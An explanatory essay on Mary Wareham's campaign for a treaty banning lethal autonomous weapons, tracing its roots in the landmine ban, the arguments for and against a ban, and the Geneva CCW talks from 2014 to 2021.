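# Mary Wareham's campaign for a treaty banning killer robots

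## From the landmine ban to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects targets from sensor data and attacks them without further human input. Diplomats call such weapons lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS, and the press mostly calls them "killer robots". Mary Wareham, a New Zealander who spent most of her career at the New York organization Human Rights Watch, was the founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organizations that wants a treaty against these weapons. She ran it from its start in October 2012 until March 2021. The coalition originally demanded a preemptive ban, meaning that states would agree to prohibit the development, production and use of these weapons before they were in general use.

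Wareham began her campaigning career with landmines. *From landmines to killer robots* (2024), an Australian profile republished by NZCity, says she wrote her master's thesis in Wellington on the implications of banning them. After a year as a researcher for the New Zealand parliament, she joined the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, where in 1996 and 1997 she assisted Jody Williams, the coordinator of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. Williams and the campaign shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize. Some profiles, including NZCity's, mistakenly call Wareham a laureate too. *Mary Wareham*, her Human Rights Watch staff biography, lists her later posts. From 1998 to 2006 she was senior advocate in the organization's Arms Division and set up Landmine Monitor, a research project that checks whether states comply with the Mine Ban Treaty. She then spent two years at Oxfam New Zealand,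 working for the treaty against cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. She was advocacy director of the Arms Division from 2012 to 2024, then deputy director of the larger division that absorbed it. As of 2026, Human Rights Watch lists her as a former deputy director.

### The method

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty to which they attach separate protocols on particular weapons. They meet in Geneva and decide by consensus. Wareham explained in the Future of Life Institute podcast *Six Experts Explain the Killer Robots Debate* (2018) that states do not vote, and a proposal passes only if nobody in the room objects. A single government can therefore prevent negotiations from starting.

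In 1996 the CCW's members, any one of which could block a decision, amended their protocol on mines to restrict the weapon but did not ban it. Governments that wanted a ban, led by Canada, then negotiated the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty outside the convention, where objectors could stay away but could not block it. A different group of states did the same for cluster munitions and finished in 2008. In a 2020 interview with the writers' group Collective 20, Wareham concluded from this that a treaty does not need a UN building, citing her own experience in venues from a football stadium in Dublin to a conference hall in Oslo.

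Before leaving the forum, campaigners form a coalition so that governments can deal with one civil society position instead of dozens. A core group of states then has to volunteer to lead, which no campaign can do for them. In SafeGround's *Mary Wareham on the Killer Robot Campaign* (2020), an interview for an Australian disarmament group, Wareham said a stand-alone process should take no more than 18 months, because committed officials and politicians move on to other jobs and the text suffers. She also ranked the clarity of a treaty and the commitment of its members above the number of signatures. She told Collective 20 that in past negotiations, any state that wanted its own system exempted from the prohibition bore the burden of proof.

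Wareham considers making the treaty work harder than getting it, and Landmine Monitor was her contribution to that work. States that don't join have no legal obligation, so campaigners rely on stigma to influence them. Bonnie Docherty, the Human Rights Watch lawyer who did most of the organization's research and writing on autonomous weapons, argued on the Future of Life Institute podcast that a ban stigmatizes the weapon, which can influence even countries that never join.

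Both treaties came after the harm, though. For a ban that came first, the campaign looks to the 1995 CCW protocol on blinding lasers. Docherty and her colleagues found that several motives behind it recur in the debate on autonomous weapons: revulsion at permanently blinding anyone, soldier or civilian, fear of an arms race, and a wish to leave peaceful uses of the technology alone. Wareham makes a narrower point about the protocol, which I think helps her side more on this question than the landmine comparison does. She told SafeGround that militaries still have lasers on ships and aim them at equipment, but do not field lasers meant to blind people.

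The protocol thus banned one use of a general technology without banning the others. It is a limited precedent, because states could give up blinding lasers and keep every other military laser, whereas the software that lets a drone find a target for a human operator may differ very little from the software that lets it attack alone. States also negotiated the protocol within the CCW, so the consensus rule there does not always prevent agreement.

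### Where the comparison strains

Campaigners against landmines could name and photograph victims, but autonomous weapons had almost none when Wareham and her colleagues began. She treats this as a reason to act. She told Collective 20 that hundreds of thousands of people had suffered from mines before the 1997 treaty, and that she still felt guilty about it. That is a good moral argument for acting early, but visible suffering is a large part of what moves governments. It has also become harder to present the campaign as preventive. In 2024 Wareham told her interviewer that it had begun as a preemptive effort and now faced "the pressures of developments and proliferation".

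A second difficulty is that autonomy is a function rather than an object like a mine. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on US guidance for autonomous weapons, argued in the Future of Life Institute podcast that successful bans tend to be simple and clear. The cluster munitions treaty has a flat prohibition, with the negotiated compromises contained in its definition of the weapon. Scharre could find no equally obvious line for autonomy. If a person spots a tank and launches a missile that searches one square kilometer for one minute, that person controls what it hits. A weapon that searches 1,000 kilometers for eight hours is different, but there is no natural cutoff between the two, and the right limit for tanks in a city may be wrong for ships at sea.

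Wareham's answer is to regulate the human role, whatever the hardware. She told SafeGround that the common element is whether there is meaningful human control, which requires a person with real understanding of the situation to decide on targets and on the use of force. She added that an armed group that wires an infrared sensor to an explosive has in effect made an antipersonnel mine, and that the mine ban had therefore already dealt with the "dumb end" of the problem. The comparison is a good one, because a mine fires on whatever trips its sensor, with nobody deciding at that moment, and states did outlaw it. But they could outlaw mines by naming the device, while a treaty on human control has to settle how much control is enough. Wareham accepted in the same interview that only a negotiation could do that. Docherty responds to the demand for a definition by saying that treaty negotiators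 usually settle the detailed wording last.

Critics also tell Wareham that landmines were the easy case. She answers, in the NZCity profile, that the task looked insurmountable then too, because more than 100 countries used mines, more than 50 produced them and millions were stockpiled. Those figures show that states will ban a weapon even when it is widely used. The comparison is weaker for the largest military powers, and she conceded to SafeGround that a treaty without the United States, Russia and China would be "challenging". Scharre's survey of weapons bans, which goes back to ancient India, includes enough successes and failures for either side to cite. The failures include twentieth-century attempts to restrict submarine warfare and attack from the air.

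The treaties that the campaign adopted as precedents have since weakened. In April 2025 Finland's prime minister announced preparations to leave the Mine Ban Treaty (Common Dreams, 2025), and Wareham publicly asked which disarmament treaties might be next. Lithuania had quit the cluster munitions convention the month before, which Humanity & Inclusion (2026), a member of the coalition behind that treaty, described as a further erosion of the norm. Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, 87 percent of them civilians, according to Mines Action Canada (2026). Wareham could fairly reply that mine casualties fell for years after 1997. Still, stigma has proved weaker among states that fear invasion than the campaigners of the 1990s had reason to expect.

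### The founding

Wareham told Collective 20 that Human Rights Watch had kept autonomous weapons on a list of possible subjects for years but lacked the time and resources to work on them. By 2011 she and her colleagues were watching developments "with growing horror" and concluded that they had to do something. Others were already calling for a ban. The launch release, Mines Action Canada's *Non-governmental organizations convene to launch Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2013), credits Williams with calling for one in an April 2011 journal article and the British group Article 36 with doing so in March 2012. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an association of roboticists, lawyers and other experts under the British computer scientist Noel Sharkey, also supported a ban.

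While Docherty interviewed people for a report, Wareham went to many of the same people in 2011 and 2012 to ask whether they shared the concern and wanted an international coalition to act on it once the report was out. Enough said yes that representatives of seven organizations met in New York on 19 October 2012 and agreed to set one up. In *Passing the Baton*, her 2021 farewell to the coordinator's job, Wareham remembers about a dozen activists starting with no funds, staff, website or allied governments, but with confidence in a "tried and tested methodology".

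Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, where Docherty also taught, published the 50-page report, *Losing Humanity*, on 19 November 2012. *Losing Humanity* argued that fully autonomous weapons would be unlikely to meet key provisions of international humanitarian law in the most common battlefield conditions of the day. That law requires fighters to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate civilian harm. Docherty also identified an accountability gap, since it would be unclear who was legally responsible for what the weapon did, and warned that a machine without compassion would be useful to an autocrat who wanted to attack his own people. She proposed a ban through an international treaty and national laws.

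Two days later the US Department of Defense issued a directive on autonomy in weapons. Human Rights Watch (2013) called it in effect the world's first moratorium on lethal fully autonomous weapons, because for up to ten years it generally allowed only systems that delivered nonlethal force. But senior officials could waive the restriction, and the organization said the directive was neither comprehensive nor permanent. Wareham was more critical in 2020, telling Collective 20 that the directive curbed use but gave development a green light.

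The campaign launched publicly in London on 23 April 2013, a day after 60 people from 33 organizations met there to plan. Nine organizations formed the steering committee, and Wareham became the initial coordinator. Much of the leadership had worked on similar campaigns before, and Wareham's role was to organize a new one using the methods they shared. Steve Goose, director of the Arms Division at Human Rights Watch, chaired the joint landmine and cluster munition coalition. Thomas Nash of Article 36 had coordinated the cluster munitions campaign for seven years, and Williams spoke at the launch.

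Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, was working in parallel with the campaigners and had finished a report to the Human Rights Council that month. He asked every state to declare a national moratorium on testing, producing, acquiring, transferring, deploying and using what he called lethal autonomous robotics until governments had agreed on an international framework. He also wanted a panel of experts to propose that framework within a year.

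Heyns's position only partly matched the campaign's. The moratorium he proposed left the final rule open, and he thought it foreseeable that such weapons could comply with the law in certain circumstances, especially if used alongside human soldiers. He put the burden of proof on those who wished to deploy them. He also anticipated that the weapons would be hard to define because they combine several technologies, many of which have other uses. For this reason, he reported, experts had argued for regulating intent or use rather than the hardware.

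States first debated the subject in an international forum when Heyns presented the report in Geneva on 30 May 2013. He warned them of "mechanical slaughter", according to Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Consensus* counts twenty countries that spoke, including China, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* records that the CCW's 117 member states agreed in November to hold a meeting of experts the following May. Within seven months of its launch, the campaign had a commitment to hold talks, but they would take place in the consensus forum that the landmine and cluster munition campaigns had given up on. In the Collective 20 interview, Wareham says Washington chose the CCW because it thought it could control the discussion there.

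### The name

The founders settled on the name "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" at the New York meeting, and Wareham says commentators mocked it at once. She defends it as effective. "It certainly was a conversation starter," she said in the NZCity profile, because everybody wanted to know what a killer robot was. The press took to the term. *Ban 'killer robots,' rights group urges* (Smith, 2012), a news story on *Losing Humanity*, opened with "Hollywood-style robots" able to shoot people without permission.

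Critics dislike that kind of sentence. Kobi Leins, who has written a book on new weapons and international law, objects in the same profile that the weapons are not sentient and do not operate as people imagine when they humanize them. She thinks the name has diverted attention from how the technology works. The campaigners have had to address the misunderstanding. Sharkey used the launch to explain that killer robots were computer-directed weapons, not self-willed Terminators. Seven years later, Wareham was still opening an interview with the same disclaimer, after her host remarked that the term sounded like a cheap science fiction film.

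A neutral term might not have helped them. Scharre finds that "autonomous weapon" also makes some people picture a Terminator and others a robot vacuum cleaner with a gun. Heyns, who chose drier language for his own report, expected criticism of emotive terms such as "killer robots" but thought governments could not ignore the strength of people's intuitive reaction to the weapons. The coalition kept the criticized term when it later shortened its name to Stop Killer Robots.

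## Her case for a ban and the objections to it

In July 2018 Wareham and Docherty made the case for a ban on the Future of Life Institute podcast. Wareham said their goal could be framed in two ways. The "negative" framing was a preemptive ban on the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. The "positive" one was to retain "meaningful human control", a phrase that Richard Moyes of Article 36 had coined, over weapons and the use of force. Only 26 countries backed a ban at that point, but virtually every government that had spoken on the subject accepted the need for some human control.

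Docherty (2018), in *Banning ‘Killer Robots’*, treated the two demands as effectively one, since a rule requiring control over a weapon's critical functions prohibits any weapon without it. That is right about use. Development and production are harder to cover this way, because a state could build a weapon capable of attacking alone and promise always to keep a person in charge of it. Some campaigners preferred the control version anyway. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, told a scientific meeting that they were lobbying for a general requirement of control rather than a complete ban on some technical capability, as Intagliata reported in *Should Robots Have a License to Kill?*

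### What counts as control

Wareham ties human control to two acts, selecting a target and firing on it, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calls the critical functions. Some governments read "human control" much more widely, she said on the Future of Life Institute podcast, and would count good programming, careful design or a legal review of the weapon. For her, "the crux of the whole thing" is who selects the target and fires. Programming, design and review all take place before anyone knows whom the weapon will attack. If they were enough, a rule requiring human control would allow nearly every weapon that an army had properly tested. Broad support for human control is therefore worth less to her than it looks, since a government can endorse the phrase and mean the wide reading.

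In her 2020 interview with SafeGround, Wareham preferred the term "control" to "judgment" or "intervention", which she thought implied a weaker role for the person. She said control requires an operator who understands the surroundings and what the system might identify as a target, and who has enough time to deliberate. The weapon has to be predictable and reliable, provide relevant information, and let a person step in after activation. There also have to be limits on where it operates, for how long and against what.

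That partly answers Davidovic (2025), who points out in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare* that people can exert control in various ways and that workable policy needs a careful taxonomy of them. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) published a harsher criticism, that states' talks have produced so little in large part because states insist on using meaningful human control to separate acceptable weapons from killer robots. That objection is still unanswered. Wareham's list names the things a treaty would have to limit but doesn't set the limits, so it doesn't settle whether Scharre's tank-hunting missile may search for two minutes or twenty. The Geneva talks have since taken up the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which Human Rights Watch (2025) called a related concept, but it leaves the same question open.

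The campaign's demand has narrowed. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), for which Docherty was lead author, calls for a ban on weapons that inherently operate without meaningful human control and on those that target people, and for regulation of the rest. Wareham asked a UN meeting for much the same in May 2025. This makes the campaign easier to defend. In 2018, Scharre remarked that it is sometimes unclear whether critics object to weapons that target people or to weapons that target anything, and that a radar is easier to identify accurately than a combatant out of uniform.

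### Machines that might err less

Wareham said on the Future of Life Institute podcast that Human Rights Watch always starts with the law, but the first concern she described there was moral. She said that letting a machine take human life crosses a line, and she called it abhorrent. Later in the program, Asaro supported this view by arguing that killing is generally wrong, with exceptions such as self-defense, and that anyone claiming an exception needs reasons. A computer applies a rule when certain conditions hold, but he thinks this is different from having a reason, even if someone programmed the rule in advance.

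One reply to the moral argument is that the officer who launched the weapon had reasons, just as a gunner does who never sees where the shell lands. This reply works when the officer knows what is in the area, but it is weak for a weapon that searches a wide area for hours, because nobody has considered the particular person it kills. The moral argument is therefore strongest against the weapons that Scharre thinks are new.

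Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, objects to a ban out of concern for civilians. He has long argued that machines might in time obey the laws of war better than soldiers, because they feel no fear or anger and need not shoot first to save themselves. In the Future of Life Institute's *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons with Paul Scharre* (2020), Scharre describes a legal version of this view. It holds that the laws of war govern effects, so if a machine someday harms fewer civilians, armies should use it, much as people should use self-driving cars if they crash less.

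Wareham told SafeGround that she didn't think anyone believed an ethical killer robot was possible, and that even if it were, "stupid" autonomous weapons would arrive first. Her first claim is too confident, but her second is a better argument because armies in a hurry will field what is cheap and available. ICRAC's *Statement on Technical Considerations in Open Informal Meeting at UNGA 1st Committee* (2025), which Asaro delivered for the roboticists' committee, also predicts that autonomous weapons will increase civilian harm, not reduce it. Evidence could overturn this forecast, as it could Arkin's.

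Human Rights Watch argued in its 2018 report *Heed the Call* that even a machine able to protect life adequately would be unable to respect human dignity, because it cannot appreciate what a life is worth. This position is consistent, but anyone who holds it must be willing to forgo a weapon that would have spared some civilians. The campaigners prefer to dispute that such a weapon will exist. Scharre gives them some support by suggesting that human reluctance to kill may hold back some of the worst violence in war, although he also considers what killing does to soldiers, including trauma and suicide.

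### Judgment and misidentification

The legal argument depends on what machines can perceive and weigh. Wareham presented it to the UN in Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Humanitarian Considerations to UNGA Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). Fighters often operate among civilians out of uniform, so telling them apart means judging their intentions from subtle behavior. Proportionality is harder still, because a commander has to decide case by case whether the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage.

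Human Rights Watch used to support this by saying that nobody could program a machine in advance for every situation it might meet. That argument is weaker now, because systems that learn from data don't need a rule for every situation, and by 2025 the organization was writing "pre-programmed or trained". The statement Wareham read out also acknowledges that technology might improve compliance with the rule on distinction. Her argument about proportionality is stronger. Engineers can measure how often a system mistakes a farmer for a fighter, but there is no agreed scale for comparing civilian deaths with the capture of a bridge, so there is no obvious way to test whether a machine has compared them correctly. Human commanders have no such scale either, and the law relies on their common sense and good faith.

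Defenders of limited use say the problem disappears where there are no civilians, such as at sea or in empty desert. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) cites the precedent of cluster munitions, whose proponents also gave the example of a lone military target in the desert. Even generally responsible armies later used them widely in populated areas. Scharre, who is skeptical of a ban, agrees that a treaty allowing autonomous weapons only outside populated areas would be unlikely to hold in combat.

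In June 2025 Wareham told the UN journalist Lennon, in *As AI evolves, pressure mounts to regulate ‘killer robots’*, that people with disabilities are at particular risk because of how they move, and that a machine can mistake a wheelchair for a weapon. She added that facial recognition may fail to correctly identify people with different skin tones. A developer would reply that better data can fix these errors, and it probably can fix some of them. But Wareham also fears accurate systems, which could be more dangerous in the wrong hands. She warned SafeGround that the ability to sort people into categories would suit somebody who wanted to kill an entire group.

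### Who answers for an unlawful killing

Wareham's claim that killer robots would create an accountability gap rests on *Mind the Gap*, in which Human Rights Watch considered everyone a court might hold responsible. Trying the weapon itself would be pointless because it has no criminal intent, international courts generally try only human beings, and it could not experience punishment. A commander would be directly liable only if they deployed the weapon intending to commit a crime.

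That leaves command responsibility, under which superiors answer for crimes by subordinates that they failed to prevent or punish. Human Rights Watch found four obstacles:

- The subordinate has to commit a crime, and a machine without intent cannot.
- The commander has to know of the crime or have alarming information about it. It is unclear whether one robot's mistake would put a commander on notice about every robot with the same software.
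- The commander has to be able to prevent or punish it. Nobody can punish a machine, and it may act too fast for anyone to stop.
- The commander has to have effective control, which a broken communications link or a programming error can remove.

Programmers and manufacturers would mostly escape criminal liability because they neither intended nor foresaw the particular killing. Civil suits against them are hardly more likely to succeed. Victims would need money and technical experts, and in the United States the military is immune from suits over wartime combat, as are contractors who built a weapon to government specifications. A plaintiff who overcame the immunity would still have to prove a defect in very complex software. No-fault compensation would pay the victims without holding anyone to blame.

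Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war, thinks the existing rules are adequate because someone always decides to field the weapon and can be held accountable for that decision. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American law professors who oppose a ban, add that the laws of war have traditionally relied more on holding states responsible than on trying individuals. Human Rights Watch accepts that a court could convict a commander who deliberately misused the weapon, and that holding the state responsible would be relatively easy. But it maintains that neither gives victims a culprit in the ordinary case, where nobody foresaw the attack.

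Much of the accountability gap predates autonomous weapons. The American immunities also protect the makers of piloted aircraft, and Asaro observed on the Future of Life Institute podcast that armies generally don't pay when they blow up the wrong building. Wareham told SafeGround that the victims of drone strikes in Afghanistan, Somalia and Yemen have had no justice either. Autonomy makes intent easier to deny. In Asaro's example, a commander suspects that a system will devastate a village, privately wants it to, and sends it out knowing that a prosecutor could hardly prove intent.

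States could prosecute that commander if they made it a crime to deploy such a weapon recklessly, so the accountability gap is a better argument for new law than for a ban in particular. Human Rights Watch replies that any law permitting limited use creates the cases in which no one can be held responsible. In March 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026) welcomed a line in the Geneva draft text recognizing that responsibility cannot be transferred to machines. That line rules out blaming the weapon, but a court would still have to identify the person responsible.

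### The Martens Clause

Campaigners can invoke the Martens Clause against weapons that existing law does not address. The Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens proposed it in 1899 to break a deadlock at the Hague Peace Conference over the powers of occupying armies. In cases that no treaty covers, its modern form protects civilians and combatants under established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Wareham relied on the clause in Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Ethical Considerations to UNGA Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), calling it a legal obligation to consider ethics.

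The argument from humanity is that people treat each other humanely because they feel compassion and understand context, and that machines do neither. To support the argument from public conscience, Human Rights Watch cites opinion polls and statements by governments, scientists and religious leaders. More recently, when Pope Leo XIV presented his first encyclical in May 2026, his sharpest words were about AI in warfare, according to *The machines must not choose who dies* (Owuamanam, 2026), a Jesuit's argument for a binding treaty.

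Experts disagree about how much legal force the clause has. *Heed the Call* acknowledges that some read it only as a reminder that conduct isn't lawful merely because no treaty forbids it. Others treat humanity and conscience as independent standards, so that a weapon offending either would already be illegal. The jurist Antonio Cassese took a middle view and used humanity and conscience to interpret doubtful rules. Human Rights Watch claims only that states must consider them, which is easy to defend but won't stop a government that considers them and goes ahead anyway. Skeptics can also argue that there is no gap in the law to fill, since the general rules on distinction and proportionality apply to every weapon.

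Another problem with the evidence of public conscience is that the campaign helps to produce it. *Heed the Call* advises governments to voice their opposition to develop the public conscience further. It also counts the broad support for human control as close to support for a ban, although some of those governments may have understood "human control" more loosely. This doesn't mean the opposition is insincere, but it does make the Martens Clause more useful for persuading diplomats than for winning a case in court.

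### Dictators, armed groups and police

On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Wareham asked what would happen when dictators, military regimes and armed groups got hold of autonomous weapons. Docherty thought this was inevitable and said that supporters of regulation assume users will follow the rules. Scharre has pointed out that autonomous weapons could remove one of the last checks on a dictator, which is that troops may refuse to fire on their own people, as some did when the Eastern Bloc fell.

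The people Wareham fears most are also the least likely to obey a treaty. Scharre's objection covers ordinary governments too, which keep armies because they don't trust one another and will each worry that a rival is cheating. Inspectors would have a hard time reassuring them, since the forbidden part is software, and this problem of verification is the largest weakness in Wareham's case. Asked what the public could do, she told SafeGround that she often hears that a ban would be unverifiable and that no big country would sign, but that she would rather work with people who are taking action. That is sensible advice for a campaigner, but it doesn't answer the objection. Human Rights Watch has argued that a total ban is easier to enforce than partial limits, which is plausible for a device like a mine but much less so for software.

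Scharre doubts that humanitarian appeals will move the major powers, because most past bans came from great powers worried about their own security. Wareham answers this objection better, because she also makes an argument about security. Roboticists warned her that two opposing systems could react to each other and escalate until nobody could call them back, much as trading algorithms have crashed stock markets. A German general privately told her that he wanted an equivalent of the chemical weapons convention for autonomous weapons. Remarks like that are hard to weigh, as she admits, and she dislikes how many of her talks with the military happen in private.

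Wareham's concern has always extended beyond the battlefield. She raised policing and border control in 2018, and in 2021 she wrote a Human Rights Watch dispatch called *Don't Arm Robots in Policing*. The law on lethal force is stricter for policing than for war, and police may use it only when it is necessary, proportionate and a last resort to protect life. Human Rights Watch argues in *A Hazard to Human Rights* that a machine cannot talk anyone into putting down a knife, and that a frightened person may not know how to behave in front of one. At a protest, the machine would have to tell mock weapons from real ones and peaceful marchers from violent ones, and the threat of its use might keep people from attending.

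Scharre said in 2020 that he didn't really meet police or homeland security officials who wanted such weapons, though he accepted the concern, since military equipment has often ended up with American police. The UN Human Rights Committee has said that states must never use fully autonomous weapons against people at an assembly. A new treaty therefore looks less urgent for policing, even though the argument against the weapons is stronger there, because nobody can claim military necessity and Arkin's main example, the soldier who might panic under fire, doesn't apply.

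### Waiting, and rules that do not bind

Some governments would rather wait and see what the technology can do. Docherty answered them on the Future of Life Institute podcast with the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay when there is a significant risk of public harm. The principle alone doesn't settle much, because anyone who agrees with Arkin thinks banning the weapons also carries a risk to civilians. But events have weakened the case for waiting. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) names Ukrainian, Russian and Israeli products among autonomous weapons that already use AI in critical functions.

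The United States has offered policy in place of a treaty. Scharre led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 directive 3000.09, which the department revised in 2023. It requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Wareham avoids the word "judgment", and "appropriate" lets the Pentagon decide how much is enough. She still found the glossary revealing because it listed what could go wrong, including hacking and spoofing. American officials told her in 2013 that the directive had taken months of argument among field soldiers, military lawyers and weapons buyers, and she believed them. But the directive binds only the US military, and the US government can rewrite it.

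Washington took a similar approach abroad with its 2023 Political Declaration on the military use of AI, which is also voluntary. The outcomes of the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands began that year, are voluntary too. In June 2026, Human Rights Watch, which no longer listed Wareham on its staff, complained that such initiatives stay at the level of abstract "responsibility" and may obscure duties that states already have. Wareham had objected to this approach in 2018, before the declaration or the summits existed, saying that a non-binding declaration of principles on human control "sounds good" but "doesn't go nearly far enough".

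Scharre thinks she puts too much weight on legal form. Armies have broken binding treaties in wartime and have sometimes kept to unwritten limits. He would have governments agree on what people should decide in war before they choose what sort of document to put it in. Wareham's best reply is to ask governments that say they have no plans to build these weapons why they object to a ban. Scharre had already given the likely answer for the United States, whose defense leaders say they intend to keep a human in the loop but often add that they might have to take the human out if other countries do.

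## The Geneva talks, 2014 to 2021

The CCW's member states held informal meetings on autonomous weapons in May 2014, 2015 and 2016. In *Report on Activities*, Wareham (2018) counted 87 states at the first, 90 at the second and 94 at the third. The member states then set up the Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in November 2017, chaired by the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill. Campaigners could attend and speak, but the convention did not accept working papers from them.

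None of these meetings lasted more than a week. Wareham told the Future of Life Institute in July 2018 that governments had spent only about five weeks on the subject in four years. She thought getting them to want a treaty was the slow part.

### Who objected, and to what

By 2018 states were arguing about whether to negotiate a treaty. In her *Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* on 9 April, Wareham (2018) asked them to start on a ban treaty without delay, specify the human control they required over individual attacks, and pass national laws in the meantime. Austria and a group of African states supported a treaty that week. France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States explicitly rejected negotiating new law, and about two dozen other states, mostly European, saw no need for it yet. In July Wareham named only Israel, Russia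 and the United States as the obstacles, because they argued it was too early to decide where the talks should lead.

In August, Austria, Brazil and Chile formally proposed negotiating a legally binding instrument on human control, while France and Germany preferred a political declaration. The meeting recommended neither. *Mind the downward spiral* (Acheson, 2018) names Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States as the five countries that blocked everything except further discussion. Acheson's organization belongs to the campaign, but the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Impede Steps to Ban ‘Killer Robots’* gives a similar account and reports that nearly every country present opposed deploying fully autonomous weapons.

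The delegates argued until after one on Saturday morning, often over single words. The five objectors called action "premature" and wanted the group to explore the weapons' possible "benefits". Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, Cuba, Ecuador and Mexico refused to accept any principles that mentioned benefits. The need for consensus helped them too, because governments that couldn't get a treaty could still block wording they disliked. Russia and the United States also argued that human rights law did not necessarily apply to autonomous weapons, although Acheson recalls wide agreement in 2016 that it did. This dispute mattered beyond the wording because human rights law governs the use of force by police.

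The session produced ten "possible guiding principles". One held that people must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines. Wareham told Global News that such language wasn't binding. But in her *Statement on the Way Forward* at the CCW's annual meeting in November, Wareham (2018) called the sentence on human responsibility the year's most significant result and said states had shown that they could negotiate. She wanted at least four weeks of talks in 2019 and a new protocol by 2020. Most governments preferred ten days, and the states agreed only to continue talking.

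In the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities 2018* (2021), Wareham accused a small group of states of abusing consensus to thwart the majority. "Abusing" is a loaded word here, because those states were using the rule as intended. Military powers accept a forum like the CCW partly because nobody can outvote them there, and without the consensus rule some might have stayed away.

Wareham was blunter in June 2019, when the chair circulated six pages of draft conclusions. In *Statement to the CCW Consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, she refused to comment on anything but the recommendations. She asked what a "normative instrument" would be if it wasn't legally binding, and why states would discuss best practices for weapons that, according to the convention, did not yet exist. She said that although the campaign often claimed momentum was building, the talks were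 "moving backwards". She added that if the CCW would not negotiate a treaty, the states that wanted one would do so elsewhere.

Russia and the United States again called a treaty premature that August. States added an eleventh guiding principle, on human-machine interaction, but it allows for a human role at various stages of a weapon's life. That is close to the broad reading of human control that Wareham had warned about. At the end of the year, states set aside four weeks over 2020 and 2021 to discuss a "normative and operational framework", with results due by the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021. Wareham called such commitments "diplomatic treading water", Human Rights Watch reported, and said states needed a new forum by 2021 at the latest.

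### The treaty the campaign proposed

In November 2019 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots gave governments an outline of what they might negotiate, *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, which Docherty and her law students wrote. The treaty would apply to every weapon that selects and attacks targets by processing sensor data. It would begin with a general obligation to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force, in war and in policing. Docherty applied this obligation to conduct rather than particular machines so that it would cover technology nobody had foreseen.

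She then proposed to prohibit the development, production and use of weapons that by their nature attack without such control. The prohibition could also cover weapons that target people, even under human control, because they reduce a person to data such as weight, heat or sound. Other weapons within the treaty's scope would remain legal, but states would have positive obligations to keep them under control. Docherty drew these obligations from the elements of control that Wareham also listed to SafeGround, such as limits on how long and over what area a weapon operates.

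In *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a companion paper of questions and answers, Docherty (2020) explained how the treaty would apply to existing weapons. Israel's Iron Dome and the US Navy's Phalanx gun both fire automatically at incoming missiles or rockets. The treaty would cover them but probably not restrict them, since they attack munitions within tight limits and a person can override them. She also narrowed the ban on development, which would apply to research only if the technology could serve no purpose except fully autonomous weapons or if its developers explicitly intended it for them. This makes the ban easier to accept, but developers of technology with other uses could avoid it by not disclosing that they intended it for such weapons.

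The campaign had originally demanded a total ban on fully autonomous weapons. The new proposal went further in one respect, since it would outlaw a sentry gun that selects and fires on people even if the gun had an attentive operator. Docherty wrote in November 2019 that a treaty "could" prohibit such weapons, and three months later she presented the prohibition as part of the proposal. By November 2021 it was a firm demand in Stop Killer Robots' guide for policymakers, *Stopping Killer Robots* (2021).

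The campaign now accepted regulating other weapons, an approach Docherty had argued against. She had said in 2018 that a weapon could not be restricted to certain circumstances once it existed, yet limits on time and area are restrictions of that kind. She replies that the positive obligations fill a gap and create no exceptions to the ban. That is formally true, but a missile that its operator can set to search for either a minute or a day does not inherently lack human control, so the treaty would depend on the operator choosing the minute. The change was probably wise, because a treaty that outlawed Phalanx would have lost the support of every navy that relies on it.

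Docherty's example of an inherently unacceptable weapon was a system too complex for its users to understand, such as one that applies force based on machine learning. This example has become harder to defend because machine learning is now the usual way to make software recognize a vehicle.

When the expert group met in September 2020, the states that favored new law also wanted a combination of prohibitions and regulations. *Areas of Alignment* (2021), by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, found that their views closely matched the campaign's proposal. The clinic had helped write that proposal, so it was not neutral, but it identified specific common ground, including predictability, reliability, and limits on time and place.

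### The list of countries

Wareham kept a public list of governments' positions on killer robots. In May 2018 it had four headings: the 85 states that had spoken about them in a multilateral forum, at least 32 that wanted new international law, about a dozen that opposed it, and 26 that called for a ban. In August 2020 she expanded the list into the Human Rights Watch report *Stopping Killer Robots*, which describes the positions of 97 countries, 30 of which wanted a ban.

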